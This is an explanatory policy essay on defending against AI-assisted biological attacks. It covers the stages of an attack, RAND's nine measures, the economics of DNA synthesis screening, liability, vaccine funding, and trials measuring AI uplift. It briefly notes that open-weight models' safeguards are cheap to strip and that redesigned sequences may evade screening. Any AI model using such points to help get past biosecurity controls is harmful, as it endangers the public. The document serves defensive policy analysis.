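# Government action against AI-enabled biological attacks: which defences need public authority

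## How a biological attack is carried out and where it can be stopped

A biological attack is the deliberate release of a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease, such as a virus or bacterium) or a toxin (a poison produced by a living thing) to harm people, animals or crops. Toxins and many pathogens harm only those exposed to the release itself. Some pathogens are also transmissible, meaning they spread from person to person, so a single release could cause a pandemic.

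Few people have ever had the skill, the materials and the will to carry out a biological attack. Artificial intelligence (AI) may increase that number. Anyone can ask a chatbot to explain laboratory science, and researchers now use specialised models to design proteins and small genomes. Researchers and officials have proposed many defences in response. Companies can put some of these in place on their own, but the rest need a government.

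RAND, a non-profit American research institute, built its August 2026 strategy around events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Its lead author, the biologist Steph Guerra, defended that choice in a RAND podcast (2026). A natural pandemic has already reached roughly that scale. The influenza of 1918 infected about a third of the world and killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in less than two years. COVID-19 has killed about 7 million by the confirmed count, which understates its toll, so the comparison is rough. Most pathogens lack the combination of traits that Guerra says the great pandemics shared: the disease spread easily, it killed many but not all of the people it infected, and those people had no immunity to it.

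### From intent to spread

In *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes the general path to an attack. The path begins with intent, when someone decides to pursue a biological weapon and perhaps chooses a type and a target. In the planning stage, the person gathers scientific and logistical information and works out a protocol. Some plans include an optional design step to give a pathogen or toxin new properties.

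Up to this point the work is all on paper or on a screen. The attacker then has to obtain material, produce and test the agent, and put it into a form fit for release, which specialists call weaponization. After the attacker releases the agent, a transmissible pathogen may spread with no further effort. Batalis notes that real projects are messier, because people backtrack and repeat steps when experiments fail.

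Obtaining material has changed more in recent decades than any other stage. Researchers once needed a physical sample of an organism to work with its genes. Today they can order synthetic DNA, which a company makes from a written sequence. Laboratories use it every day in medicine, agriculture and basic research. Some make their own with a benchtop synthesizer, so their orders no longer go through an outside supplier who could check them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call synthesis the natural place for a safeguard because that is where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule, whatever tool produced the design.

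An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the chance of success, P, is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance that a stage succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Suppose, for illustration, that a would-be attacker has an even chance of producing a workable plan and one chance in a hundred of getting the laboratory work right. Perfect help with planning would at most double P, while help with the laboratory work could multiply it by up to a hundred. A safeguard that halves the chance of success at any one stage also halves P. The expected number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try, so a technology that encourages more attempts adds risk even if it leaves P unchanged.

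### Where AI might matter

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text and answer in text, so they are most obviously relevant to planning. They might also help a novice in the laboratory understand why an experiment failed, and Guerra raises the possibility that a model could motivate someone to attempt an attack in the first place. Batalis is less convinced that chatbots matter much for planning, because much of what they can tell a non-expert is already in scientific papers, laboratory guides and online videos. On this view, their main attraction is ease of use. Experiments are needed to measure uplift, meaning improvement over what the same person could do with other resources. Chan and colleagues interpret the trials so far as showing gains mainly in digital tasks, with hands-on skill still a substantial barrier.

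Biological design tools are a different kind of model. They learn from biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts, so they belong to the optional design step. Chan and colleagues distinguish several achievements that people often confuse. Predicting a protein's shape is different from designing a protein that works. Writing a whole genome is harder, and building a living organism from it is harder still. Even then, a new organism is not necessarily dangerous. Researchers have used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to write genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable in the laboratory. No published study has yet taken a novel human pathogen from AI design to experimental proof.

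Guerra adds that both kinds of model might help someone get past the controls on materials. Software that checks DNA orders has often compared them with known hazardous sequences. Chan and colleagues worry that such software may fail to recognise a redesigned sequence that looks unfamiliar but does the same thing.

A developer's ability to limit misuse depends a good deal on how it releases a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where the developer can't monitor its use. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models. In a RAND interview, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she reported that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly trivial. Biological tools are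 often open as well. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

In August 2026 Guerra told Axios that AI capabilities in biology were advancing very fast but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

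### Lone actors, groups and states

States have run the largest biological weapons programmes. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cites the enormous Soviet effort and the US State Department's concerns about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. But it thinks states are unlikely to mount large-scale biological attacks in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Lone individuals, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have attempted attacks more than once, with limited success, which CNAS attributes to the difficulty of building and using such weapons.

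AI would help some kinds of attacker more than others. Chan and colleagues judge that a lone actor gains information and troubleshooting help but still lacks expertise and practical experience. A group can pool skills and equipment, so it has a better chance of turning information into a working operation. States are already highly capable and gain less in relative terms, though even a modest improvement could matter more in a programme that already has specialists, private data and automated laboratories. Insiders with legitimate access to a laboratory or a sensitive system can get around the identity checks and monitoring that would stop an outsider. These assessments rest more on judgement than on measurement, and Chan and colleagues ask for evaluations that report uplift separately for each kind of user.

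Differences between attackers matter for policy because a measure that stops one may be irrelevant to another. For example, controls on DNA suppliers could stop a student with a grudge who needs a supplier, but not a government with its own DNA synthesis facilities.

### RAND's nine measures

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (Guerra et al., RAND, 2026) starts from this point. It compares what different kinds of attacker can do at each step from the first idea to weaponization, looks for places where a safeguard would make an attack harder, and arrives at nine measures under four aims.

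| Aim | Measures | Stage affected | Attacker most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing access to information | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive AI systems | Planning and design | Individuals with few resources |
| Disrupting access to materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Obtaining material | Individuals with few resources |
| Detecting misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Planning to production | Actors able to get around access controls |
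| Deterring attack | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Intent, and spread if deterrence fails | Well-funded groups and states |

Managed access means letting verified users work with a powerful tool or dataset while keeping it from everyone else. Guerra offers human genome data as a precedent, since researchers can already study it under rules that protect privacy. Managed access hinders legitimate research if the checks are slow or the definition of a legitimate user is too narrow. She proposes tiers, with the tightest conditions only on the data most open to misuse.

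Screening is the best-known control on materials. Before making or shipping an order, a supplier of synthetic DNA checks who the customer is and whether the order contains a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. RAND wants to extend such checks to more products that could go into a biological weapon.

An attacker may deal with several AI services, DNA suppliers and equipment vendors, each of which sees only a small and ambiguous part of the activity. Detecting the pattern requires combining what they each see, and no single entity can provide the infrastructure for that alone, according to findings from the report reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire.

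Deterrence works by changing what an attacker expects. Attribution, which means establishing who caused an outbreak or made an agent, can make an attacker expect punishment. Early warning and quick response can make an attacker expect failure, because a health system that finds an outbreak early can isolate cases and distribute medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) before the disease spreads far. Batalis therefore lists surveillance and attribution among the policies that affect intent, the first stage of an attack, although both are used after a release. These capabilities deter only attackers who know about them and believe they work. An apocalyptic group may not fear punishment, but it might still give up on a weapon it expected to fail.

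RAND argues for layers of defence because a determined actor can get around any single measure. If four layers each stopped half of all attempts, and did so independently, only one attempt in sixteen would get through. But the layers can fail together. A state that trains its own models and makes its own DNA escapes most controls on information and materials, and also leaves fewer traces with outside companies. Guerra acknowledges that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state programme. Against such a state, the strategy relies heavily on deterrence.

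The scheme is based on expert judgement about where friction would help, and nobody has tested the nine measures together. RAND states on the webinar page for *AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that donors have no influence on findings, and that it paid for the featured research from its own investment fund and unrestricted gifts, including one recommended by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

### Attackers and defenders

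An earlier RAND report explains why prevention gets so much of the attention. In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), Casey Aveggio and colleagues identified five asymmetries between attacker and defender, which Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises. Four favour the attacker:

- Speed of spread. A pathogen multiplies on its own once it is out, while a vaccine has to pass through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
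- Cost. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vaccine doses, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, and the bills keep coming.
- Number of possible agents. Science knows more than 1,500 human pathogens, to which an attacker might add engineered variants. The attacker needs only one, and also picks the time and place.
- Consequences of failure. An attacker whose attempt fails can try again, while a single failure of defence could mean a global catastrophe.

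The fifth, access to resources, favours the defender. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money and better equipment and can draw on all of open science, while an attacker has to work in secret. Aveggio and colleagues expect this lead to shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and more widely available.

Some of the attacker's advantages are weaker than they look. Most of those 1,500 pathogens could not cause a pandemic, and defences such as air disinfection work against many agents at once. The cost comparison weighs one attacker's spending against the cost of a defence that also protects people from natural outbreaks. The point about failure assumes that a failed attempt has few consequences for the attacker, which is true only if nobody is watching. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of exposure over ten attempts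 would be about 65%. Speed is a much stronger advantage, because the defender is behind once a transmissible pathogen is spreading. The defender's greater resources therefore do most good before release, while the attacker still has to find material and work undetected.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the vocabulary of offence and defence, which it traces to nearly fifty years of writing mainly about conventional and nuclear conflict. It argues that people who worry about catastrophe rely too much on defensive technology and work too little on the political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate risks and neutralise threats. This objection is strongest where the attackers are states, because better chatbot filters do not restrain governments.

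### Who can act

*Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) draws on a January 2026 workshop that brought together 22 participants to propose measures and say who would be responsible for them. At a second meeting in May, 15 policy specialists were asked what resources each measure would need and what might obstruct it. RAND published the proceedings of that meeting under the same title. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, calls on the United States to invest in disease surveillance, medical countermeasures, attribution, safeguards for AI models and better screening of DNA orders.

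A party that is able to stop an attack does not always have the motive to do so. An AI company can guard the model it hosts, but it cannot control a copy on someone else's computer. A DNA supplier can turn a customer away, but it loses the sale and may never learn that the customer went to a competitor. Neither company can open a criminal investigation, negotiate with a foreign government or compel a rival to take the same precautions. Governments can do all three, but their existing powers have gaps. Batalis finds that most American oversight of research applies only to federally funded work, and RAND warns that several of its measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

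Some defences also benefit everyone, whether or not they pay, so private companies have little reason to supply enough of them. Each of the nine measures therefore raises the questions of who is able to carry it out and who would actually do so.

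## Economic theory: which defences the market will not supply

Companies already sell masks, vaccines, air filters and other products that would help in an outbreak. In economic theory, markets supply too little of a product when much of its benefit goes to other people, because customers pay for the benefit they expect to get themselves.

### Public goods and free-riding

A good is public if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can exclude people who have not paid. An army that deters an invasion, for example, protects tax evaders as well as taxpayers. The definition does not depend on who supplies the good. Governments sell electricity, which is a private good, and volunteers supply a public good when they clean up a park. Technology and law can also change which goods are public, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Radio was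 a public good until digital technology allowed broadcasters to shut out people who had not paid. A club good, such as a film in a cinema, is one that many people can enjoy at once but from which the owner can exclude outsiders.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it, such as the smoke from a factory. Every public good creates external benefits, but so do many ordinary purchases. A dose of vaccine, for example, is a private good because only one person can have it, but it also creates an external benefit by making the recipient less likely to infect other people. The knowledge of how to make the vaccine is a public good unless a patent or secrecy restricts it.

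In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should supply. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive his condition for two people, Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat and must decide how big it should be. Each has a marginal rate of substitution (MRS), which is the amount of other goods that he or she would give up for one more unit of space. With a private good, each person buys until his or her own MRS equals the price. But Cecil and Dorothy both enjoy the same extra space, so they should add their valuations together and enlarge the flat until

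MRS(Cecil) + MRS(Dorothy) = c

where c is the cost of one more unit of space relative to the cost of other goods. For a whole society, the sum runs over everyone who benefits. Suppose Cecil would pay $60 for another square metre and Dorothy would pay $50. If it costs $100 they should rent it, although neither would rent it alone.

The Stanford entry gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 to build and is worth 100 to each of two people. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If one pays the full cost, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so two self-interested people build no station. Economists call this free-riding, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

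Free-riding is worse in large groups. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Members of a small group know that one refusal may make the project fail, but in a large group one contribution barely affects the outcome and few people notice if it is missing.

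A national government can tax everyone in the country and regulate polluters, but the economist Scott Barrett argues in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that countries have to supply global public goods voluntarily, because no world government can tax them or enforce an agreement. Suppose ten countries would each gain $2 million from a new disease-monitoring station that costs $5 million. No single country would build the station, even though it is worth $20 million to the group.

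### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual efforts can add up to a public good in more than one way. If gᵢ is what each party contributes and G is the amount everyone ends up with, the three standard cases are:

- Sum: G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ. Cutting greenhouse gases works this way, since a tonne counts the same wherever someone saves it.
- Weakest link: G is the smallest of the contributions. A disease is not eradicated until the last country gets rid of it.
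- Best shot: G is the largest of the contributions. Once one laboratory has found out how to make a vaccine, a second discovery adds little.

These differences change the incentives. With a sum, every country can cut back a little and rely on the others. With a weakest link, nobody can free-ride, because a country that cuts back lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. With a best shot, everyone can wait for someone else to do the job. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments and found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. They offer these differences as one explanation of why people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts.

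Barrett uses the three types to explain why some international efforts succeed. A best-shot good gets supplied if one country values it at more than its full cost. The United States valued a polio vaccine that highly, and the rest of the world got the knowledge too. If no single country values the good that much but several together do, they have to share the cost. Vaccines for tropical diseases have lagged because the countries that need them most are poor.

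Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good. Barrett cites estimates that about $100 million in international assistance produced benefits of about $1.35 billion a year, a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1 when future benefits are discounted at 3%. The last country with smallpox also had an incentive to eliminate it, since doing so would end the need for vaccination everywhere, including at home. Even so, the programme nearly failed because some poor countries lacked the means to do their part and richer countries were slow to pay for them. This suggests that the countries holding back a weakest-link good may need money more than persuasion.

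Barrett also classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a transmissible pathogen released in any country would endanger all the others. He expects countries to spend too little on prevention, since each gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit and can't count on the others to stop an attack. They spend more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. The experiments seem to conflict with this, since weakest links produced the least free-riding, but the participants knew the rules and the payoffs. A government that suspects one of nearly 200 countries of neglecting its laboratories has less reason to perfect its own.

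The label can also be applied too broadly. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, objects that Barrett applies it to human rights and to bans on cloning, where people disagree about whether the outcome is good. Most defences against pandemics easily avoid this objection, because hardly anyone wants a pandemic. Attribution fits the label less neatly, because knowing who made a weapon would benefit almost every country except the one that made it.

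### A DNA supplier's decision

Take an invented supplier that fills 100,000 orders for synthetic DNA a year. Screening costs it $2 an order, or $200,000 a year. Suppose screening lowers the annual chance that its DNA contributes to a catastrophic attack from two in a million to one in a million, and that such an attack would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm avoided is then

0.000001 × $10 trillion = $10 million a year,

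which is 50 times the cost. The supplier would suffer in a pandemic too, but only as one business among millions. If it would lose $10 million in sales, its own expected gain from screening is $10 a year. A supplier that looked only at its own accounts would not spend $200,000 to get it.

Competition further weakens the incentive to screen. Suppose the supplier has one competitor of the same size, both charge $100 an order, and other costs are $95. Without screening, each earns $5 on each of 100,000 orders, or $500,000 a year. If both screen, both can add the $2 cost of screening to the price and keep that profit. The lower risk of a scandal that would frighten customers away from the whole industry is worth another $50,000 a year to each. If only one screens, it has to hold its price at $100 and absorb the $2. It also loses a fifth of its customers to its competitor because they dislike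 the questions and delays. Its profit falls to 80,000 × $3 = $240,000, while its competitor earns 120,000 × $5 = $600,000.

| Supplier's annual profit | Competitor screens | Competitor does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier screens | $550,000 | $240,000 |
| Supplier does not screen | $600,000 | $500,000 |

Each firm earns more by not screening, whatever the other does, so each ends up with $500,000 when both could have had $550,000 by screening. This is another prisoner's dilemma. A rule that binds everyone would get both firms the higher amount, which is why a company might ask the government to regulate it.

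The rule has to be enforced, because a firm that expects its competitor to comply gains $50,000 by skipping screening. If inspectors catch a quarter of violators, the fine has to exceed $200,000 to make skipping unprofitable. If the firm expects its competitor to skip screening too, complying costs it $260,000 in lost profit, and the fine has to exceed $1.04 million. Enforcement is therefore cheaper once most firms in an industry expect the others to comply.

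Jason Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, describes a real supplier's position in much the same terms. In an opinion piece, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he writes that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that suppliers who skip it may win the order. He has signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, likewise describes the benefit of screening as essentially a positive externality.

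Cheaper screening would help, but might not be enough. Free software already compares sequences with lists of dangerous ones, so the larger expense is checking customers. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of a customer check from $14.04 to $1.18. If the hypothetical supplier's costs fell by the same proportion, it would still pay about $17,000 a year for a private gain of $10 plus whatever its reputation is worth.

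AI developers face a similar choice. A filter that stops a would-be attacker protects the public, but the developer has to pay to build it and annoys the biologists whose requests are wrongly refused. The comparison isn't exact, because a few large developers have more to lose from a disaster than a small DNA company does.

### Why lawsuits and insurance are not enough

In principle, courts could fix the supplier's incentives without any screening law. If the supplier had to pay for all the harm its carelessness caused, the $10 million of expected harm would be its own expected cost, and it would spend $200,000 to avoid it.

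The legal economist Steven Shavell set out when this works. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which he published in a journal the following year, compares lawsuits after the event with safety rules beforehand and names four things that decide between them:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm in full
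- whether it might escape a lawsuit altogether
- what each system costs to run.

Liability suits everyday accidents, where the people involved know the risks best and can usually pay. It works badly for catastrophes.

Suppose the invented supplier has assets of $50 million, or 0.0005% of the harm. Bankruptcy caps its losses at that amount, so even if a court were certain to hold it liable, the expected saving from screening would rise from $10 to only $50 a year. The case might also never reach court, because an attacker could buy from several suppliers and investigators might be unable to link the pathogen to any of them, particularly if the suppliers kept poor records. If the chance of being traced is one in ten, the expected saving is $14 a year. Courts sometimes raise damages to make up for culprits who escape, but that would not increase this supplier's expected loss, because its assets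 can't cover even the original harm.

A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, gives a stronger incentive to take care than a rule under which it always pays, because a careful company escapes liability completely instead of only making an accident less likely. But here the expected liability it escapes is only $100 a year, given a two-in-a-million annual chance of losing $50 million.

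Insurance has the same limits. A fair premium to cover the full harm from the unscreened supplier would be $20 million a year, 40 times the supplier's profit. The supplier has little reason to buy this cover, because most of the premium would go towards losses that its bankruptcy would otherwise leave to the victims. A government could make insurance compulsory, and insurers would then insist on screening to reduce their own risk. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion, so any policy would cap the payout, and a lower cap would give insurers less reason to insist on screening.

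Liability is more effective against a large AI company, which has more assets and keeps records of what users asked its hosted models, than against someone who releases an open-weight model. If an attacker uses a copy of an open-weight model, there may be no company with a record of how they used it.

Regulation also has a weakness, because officials often know less about a risk than the firms they regulate. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) therefore concludes that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation. For DNA, a law could set a minimum standard of screening and require suppliers to keep records. Lawsuits could then punish a supplier that met the minimum but ignored something suspicious it had noticed, and the records would make those suits easier to win.

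### Vaccines for attacks that may never come

A company can estimate its sales of a vaccine for a seasonal disease, but it may never sell a vaccine against a possible weapon. Suppose such a vaccine costs $1 billion to develop, and the chance of an attack with the agent it protects against is 2% each year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one attack is about 33%. If the company would earn $2 billion above manufacturing costs in the event of an attack, its expected return is about $660 million, well below the development cost even before interest. Society may still want the vaccine badly, because the lives it would save could be worth far more than $2 billion.

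The company may also be underpaid if the attack does come. Before the vaccine exists, a government wants to promise a generous price. Once the company has spent the billion, the government can save money by paying little more than the cost of manufacture. In an emergency it would be under great pressure to do so, and it could, because it is the main buyer and makes patent law. If the company expects to collect only half the revenue, its expected return falls to about $330 million. Barrett identifies the same problem with new vaccines for poor countries. Companies doubt that they will be paid, because governments find it hard to commit to covering the cost of research.

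The usual remedy is to pay before an attack. A government can fund the research, or sign a contract that pays for a working vaccine even if it is never needed. An annual fee of $60 million for 20 years would cover the hypothetical vaccine's development cost, ignoring interest. The contract moves the risk to taxpayers, who would benefit from the protection. Officials must also choose which of many possible agents to prepare for, and they may choose wrongly.

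### Eight defences and the powers they need

A government has six powers that matter here. It can compel people to act, pay with tax money, hold secrets, grant legal permission or immunity, punish, and negotiate with other states.

| Measure | Kind of good | How efforts combine | State powers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Part of a private sale, with an external benefit | Close to weakest link if attackers can find a careless supplier | Compel screening and record-keeping; punish evasion; negotiate common rules |
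| AI model safeguards | Part of a private product, with an external benefit | Close to weakest link among equally capable models | Compel testing and safeguards; hold secrets about threats; negotiate |
| Outbreak detection | Public good, national and global | Sum, with dangerous gaps where nobody is looking | Pay; compel reporting; negotiate data-sharing |
| Vaccine development | Knowledge is a public good unless patented | Best shot | Pay; grant approval and protection from lawsuits |
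| Stockpiles | Supplies are private goods; readiness is a public good | Sum | Pay; permit emergency use |
| Masks | Private good with an external benefit | Sum | Pay for reserves; compel use in high-risk workplaces |
| Indoor air cleaning | Club good or local public good | Sum across buildings | Pay in public buildings; compel through building codes |
| Attribution | Public good | Best shot for analysis, sum for evidence | Hold secrets; compel evidence; punish; negotiate access |

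A company could turn outbreak detection into a club good by selling early warnings to subscribers. Drug companies and airlines might well pay. But a warning does the most good when hospitals and health departments everywhere act on it, so a company that kept it for paying customers would waste most of its value. Countries also have reasons not to report outbreaks, since doing so can reduce trade and travel. Barrett describes how the Chinese authorities concealed the SARS outbreak while it spread abroad. The international rules of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report a new respiratory disease. Money alone would not have closed that gap, which called for negotiation.

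A trader could also stockpile masks and wait for a crisis. To profit, the trader would have to sell them at a very high price when people were desperate, and a trader who expects price controls or confiscation won't buy them. Governments that want to keep the right to cap prices in an emergency therefore have to pay for reserves in years without one.

Air cleaning depends less on the state. A filter protects everyone in the room from ordinary colds as well as from an attack, and a landlord can recover the cost through the rent. The market failure is smaller, and it arises partly because tenants can't see whether the air is clean. A published standard might achieve much of what a legal requirement would.

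Attribution is the measure for which a private substitute is hardest to imagine. Private laboratories can compare pathogen genomes and publish their findings, but they can't search a building, intercept a foreign ministry's messages or imprison anyone.

### How far private action can go

The simple model is missing something, because it predicts that suppliers will never screen voluntarily, and many do. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has had a common screening protocol for years. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, which implies that suppliers screen the other 80%.

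Concern for their reputation might lead firms to supply some defences voluntarily. Hovde and colleagues report a view in the industry that even a near-miss could be devastating if the public blamed DNA suppliers for it. Moral norms might also lead people to contribute. In a typical experiment described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ten people each receive €10 and decide in private how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A selfish player would contribute nothing, but contributions usually add up to between 40% and 60% of the best possible total. Contributions rise when players can talk face to face. They fall when the game is repeated, apparently because many people cooperate only as long as others do.

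An industry group has some of the features that help self-regulation work, since its members meet, talk and watch one another. But the most worrying suppliers are those that never joined. Self-regulation may therefore work well on average and still fail to stop an attacker who looks for an exception. How easily an attacker could find one is disputed. The Institute for Progress argues that screening would deter many attackers even if some suppliers did not do it, because attackers would not know which ones. But it thinks voluntary measures have fallen well short of the coverage required.

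Philanthropy has a better record with best-shot goods. The March of Dimes, a private American charity, paid for research on both main polio vaccines. Donors now fund free screening software that any supplier in the world can use, but they can't make every supplier install it. Their funding is also limited. The Institute for Progress counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on securing DNA synthesis.

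Some economists worry that public money merely replaces private giving. The Stanford entry's evidence is from American public radio, where each extra dollar of government funding reduced private contributions by only 12 to 19 cents. Public radio is far removed from biosecurity, but if biosecurity donors behaved similarly, most government spending would add to total funding.

Large universities and drug companies could also agree to buy only from suppliers that screen, so that careless suppliers would lose their business. The Institute for Progress spoke to at least one German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers demanded it. But those customers wanted to qualify for American federal research grants, so their demand depended on a government incentive. An attacker could also still buy from suppliers that don't screen and are content to serve customers outside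 the agreement.

### How governments fail

Even where a market supplies too little defence, a government would not necessarily do better. *Lobotomizing the Defense Brain*, a working paper from a research programme named after the free-market economist F. A. Hayek, criticises the habit of modelling national defence as the work of a benevolent and all-powerful planner. It questions whether only a national government can supply security and whether state-provided defence is always a good. This objection has some weight in biology, because states have run the largest biological weapons programmes and laboratories that study dangerous pathogens for defence can have accidents.

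Even a well-meaning government has trouble applying Samuelson's condition. It has to know what protection is worth to each citizen, and people have reason to understate this if their taxes depend on the answer. When attacks are rare, citizens may not know what protection is worth to them.

Another danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Large DNA suppliers might welcome a screening law because it would burden small ones more. A fixed compliance cost of $100,000 a year comes to $1 an order for a company with 100,000 orders and $100 an order for a company with 1,000. Hovde and colleagues, who favour a mandate, think this is unlikely to matter much. They argue that the roughly four companies that control much of the bulk market would still compete fiercely, that dozens of small ones sell specialised products for which screening is a minor cost,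 and that free software is available. They also expect regulators to adapt the rules to small firms. Regulators may not do so, however, and customer checks have been laborious enough to put off some small suppliers. The risk of capture is a good reason to keep fixed compliance costs low, but it is a weak argument against having a rule at all.

Neglect between crises may be the more serious problem. Voters rarely reward a politician for an attack that didn't happen. If the chance of a major attack is 1% a year, a government that runs down its stockpiles has a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without an attack. It saves money immediately, and any attack will probably come under a successor. This is much the same externality that keeps the DNA supplier from screening, except that the people harmed live later. Long-term contracts and protected budgets can reduce the problem, though a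 later government can usually undo them.

Secrecy protects useful things, such as intelligence sources and the weak points of screening software. It also protects officials from criticism, since outsiders can't tell whether a classified programme works. In a fast epidemic, a government may need emergency powers to restrict movement or shield vaccine makers from lawsuits. But legal protection gives companies less reason to be careful, and officials may keep their powers after the emergency ends. Thomas Hobbes argued that everyone is worse off without strong government, and concluded that the ruler's power had to be unlimited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later political theorists have mostly rejected that conclusion because unlimited power makes persecution more likely and the struggle to hold power more dangerous. Independent auditors with access to the secrets, expiry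 dates on emergency powers and review by courts would keep most of the benefits of secrecy and emergency powers while reducing the risks.

### The size of the gap

Private supply is probably enough where the buyer gets most of the benefit. People and hospitals will buy masks for everyday use, and employers may pay for cleaner air if it reduces sick leave. Charities can fund software that needs writing only once. A government that took over these tasks would add cost for little extra safety.

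Elsewhere the theory implies that markets will supply too little protection, but it does not show how much is missing or whether a particular measure is worth its cost. In the example of the DNA supplier, screening was well worth its cost because it cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a million. If it cut the chance by only one in a hundred million, the expected benefit would be $100,000 a year, half the cost of screening. The company would still have too little incentive to screen, but the government would be wrong to require it. Whether screening is worth requiring depends on how many people could carry out an attack and how often screening would stop them.

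## Trials of how much AI helps a would-be attacker

Researchers usually measure uplift with a controlled trial. They randomly assign participants to a group that gets an AI model or a group that gets only the internet, so that on average the groups differ only in their tools. Most trials have asked participants to write a plan or answer questions, and only one large trial has tested them in a laboratory.

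### Plans on paper

In a planning trial, participants play an attacker and experts score what they write. RAND published an early one in January 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since tested their own models in a similar way. Amazon ran a much larger trial, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The most recent trial is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model announced in October 2026.

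| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | 15 teams | Internet only | No significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students | Internet only | Accuracy up by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Novices | Internet only | AI users scored 2.53 times as high |
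| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Internet only | AI users earned 0.64 of the available marks against 0.37; no plan was fully workable |
| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 139 people with a little biology training | Search engine | No material uplift |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026 | 20 people | Users of Kimi K3, another open-weight model | Median score of zero in both groups |

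RAND's p-value means that if AI had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large as the one RAND found 64% of the time. But the teams used chatbots from the summer of 2023, which sometimes refused to help. By 2025 the gains looked larger. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in its 2025 trial and released it under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

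A score 2.53 times as high does not mean that an attack is 2.53 times as likely to succeed. If a plan has ten essential parts, and the control group gets two right while the AI group gets five, the AI group scores 2.5 times as high but both plans still fail.

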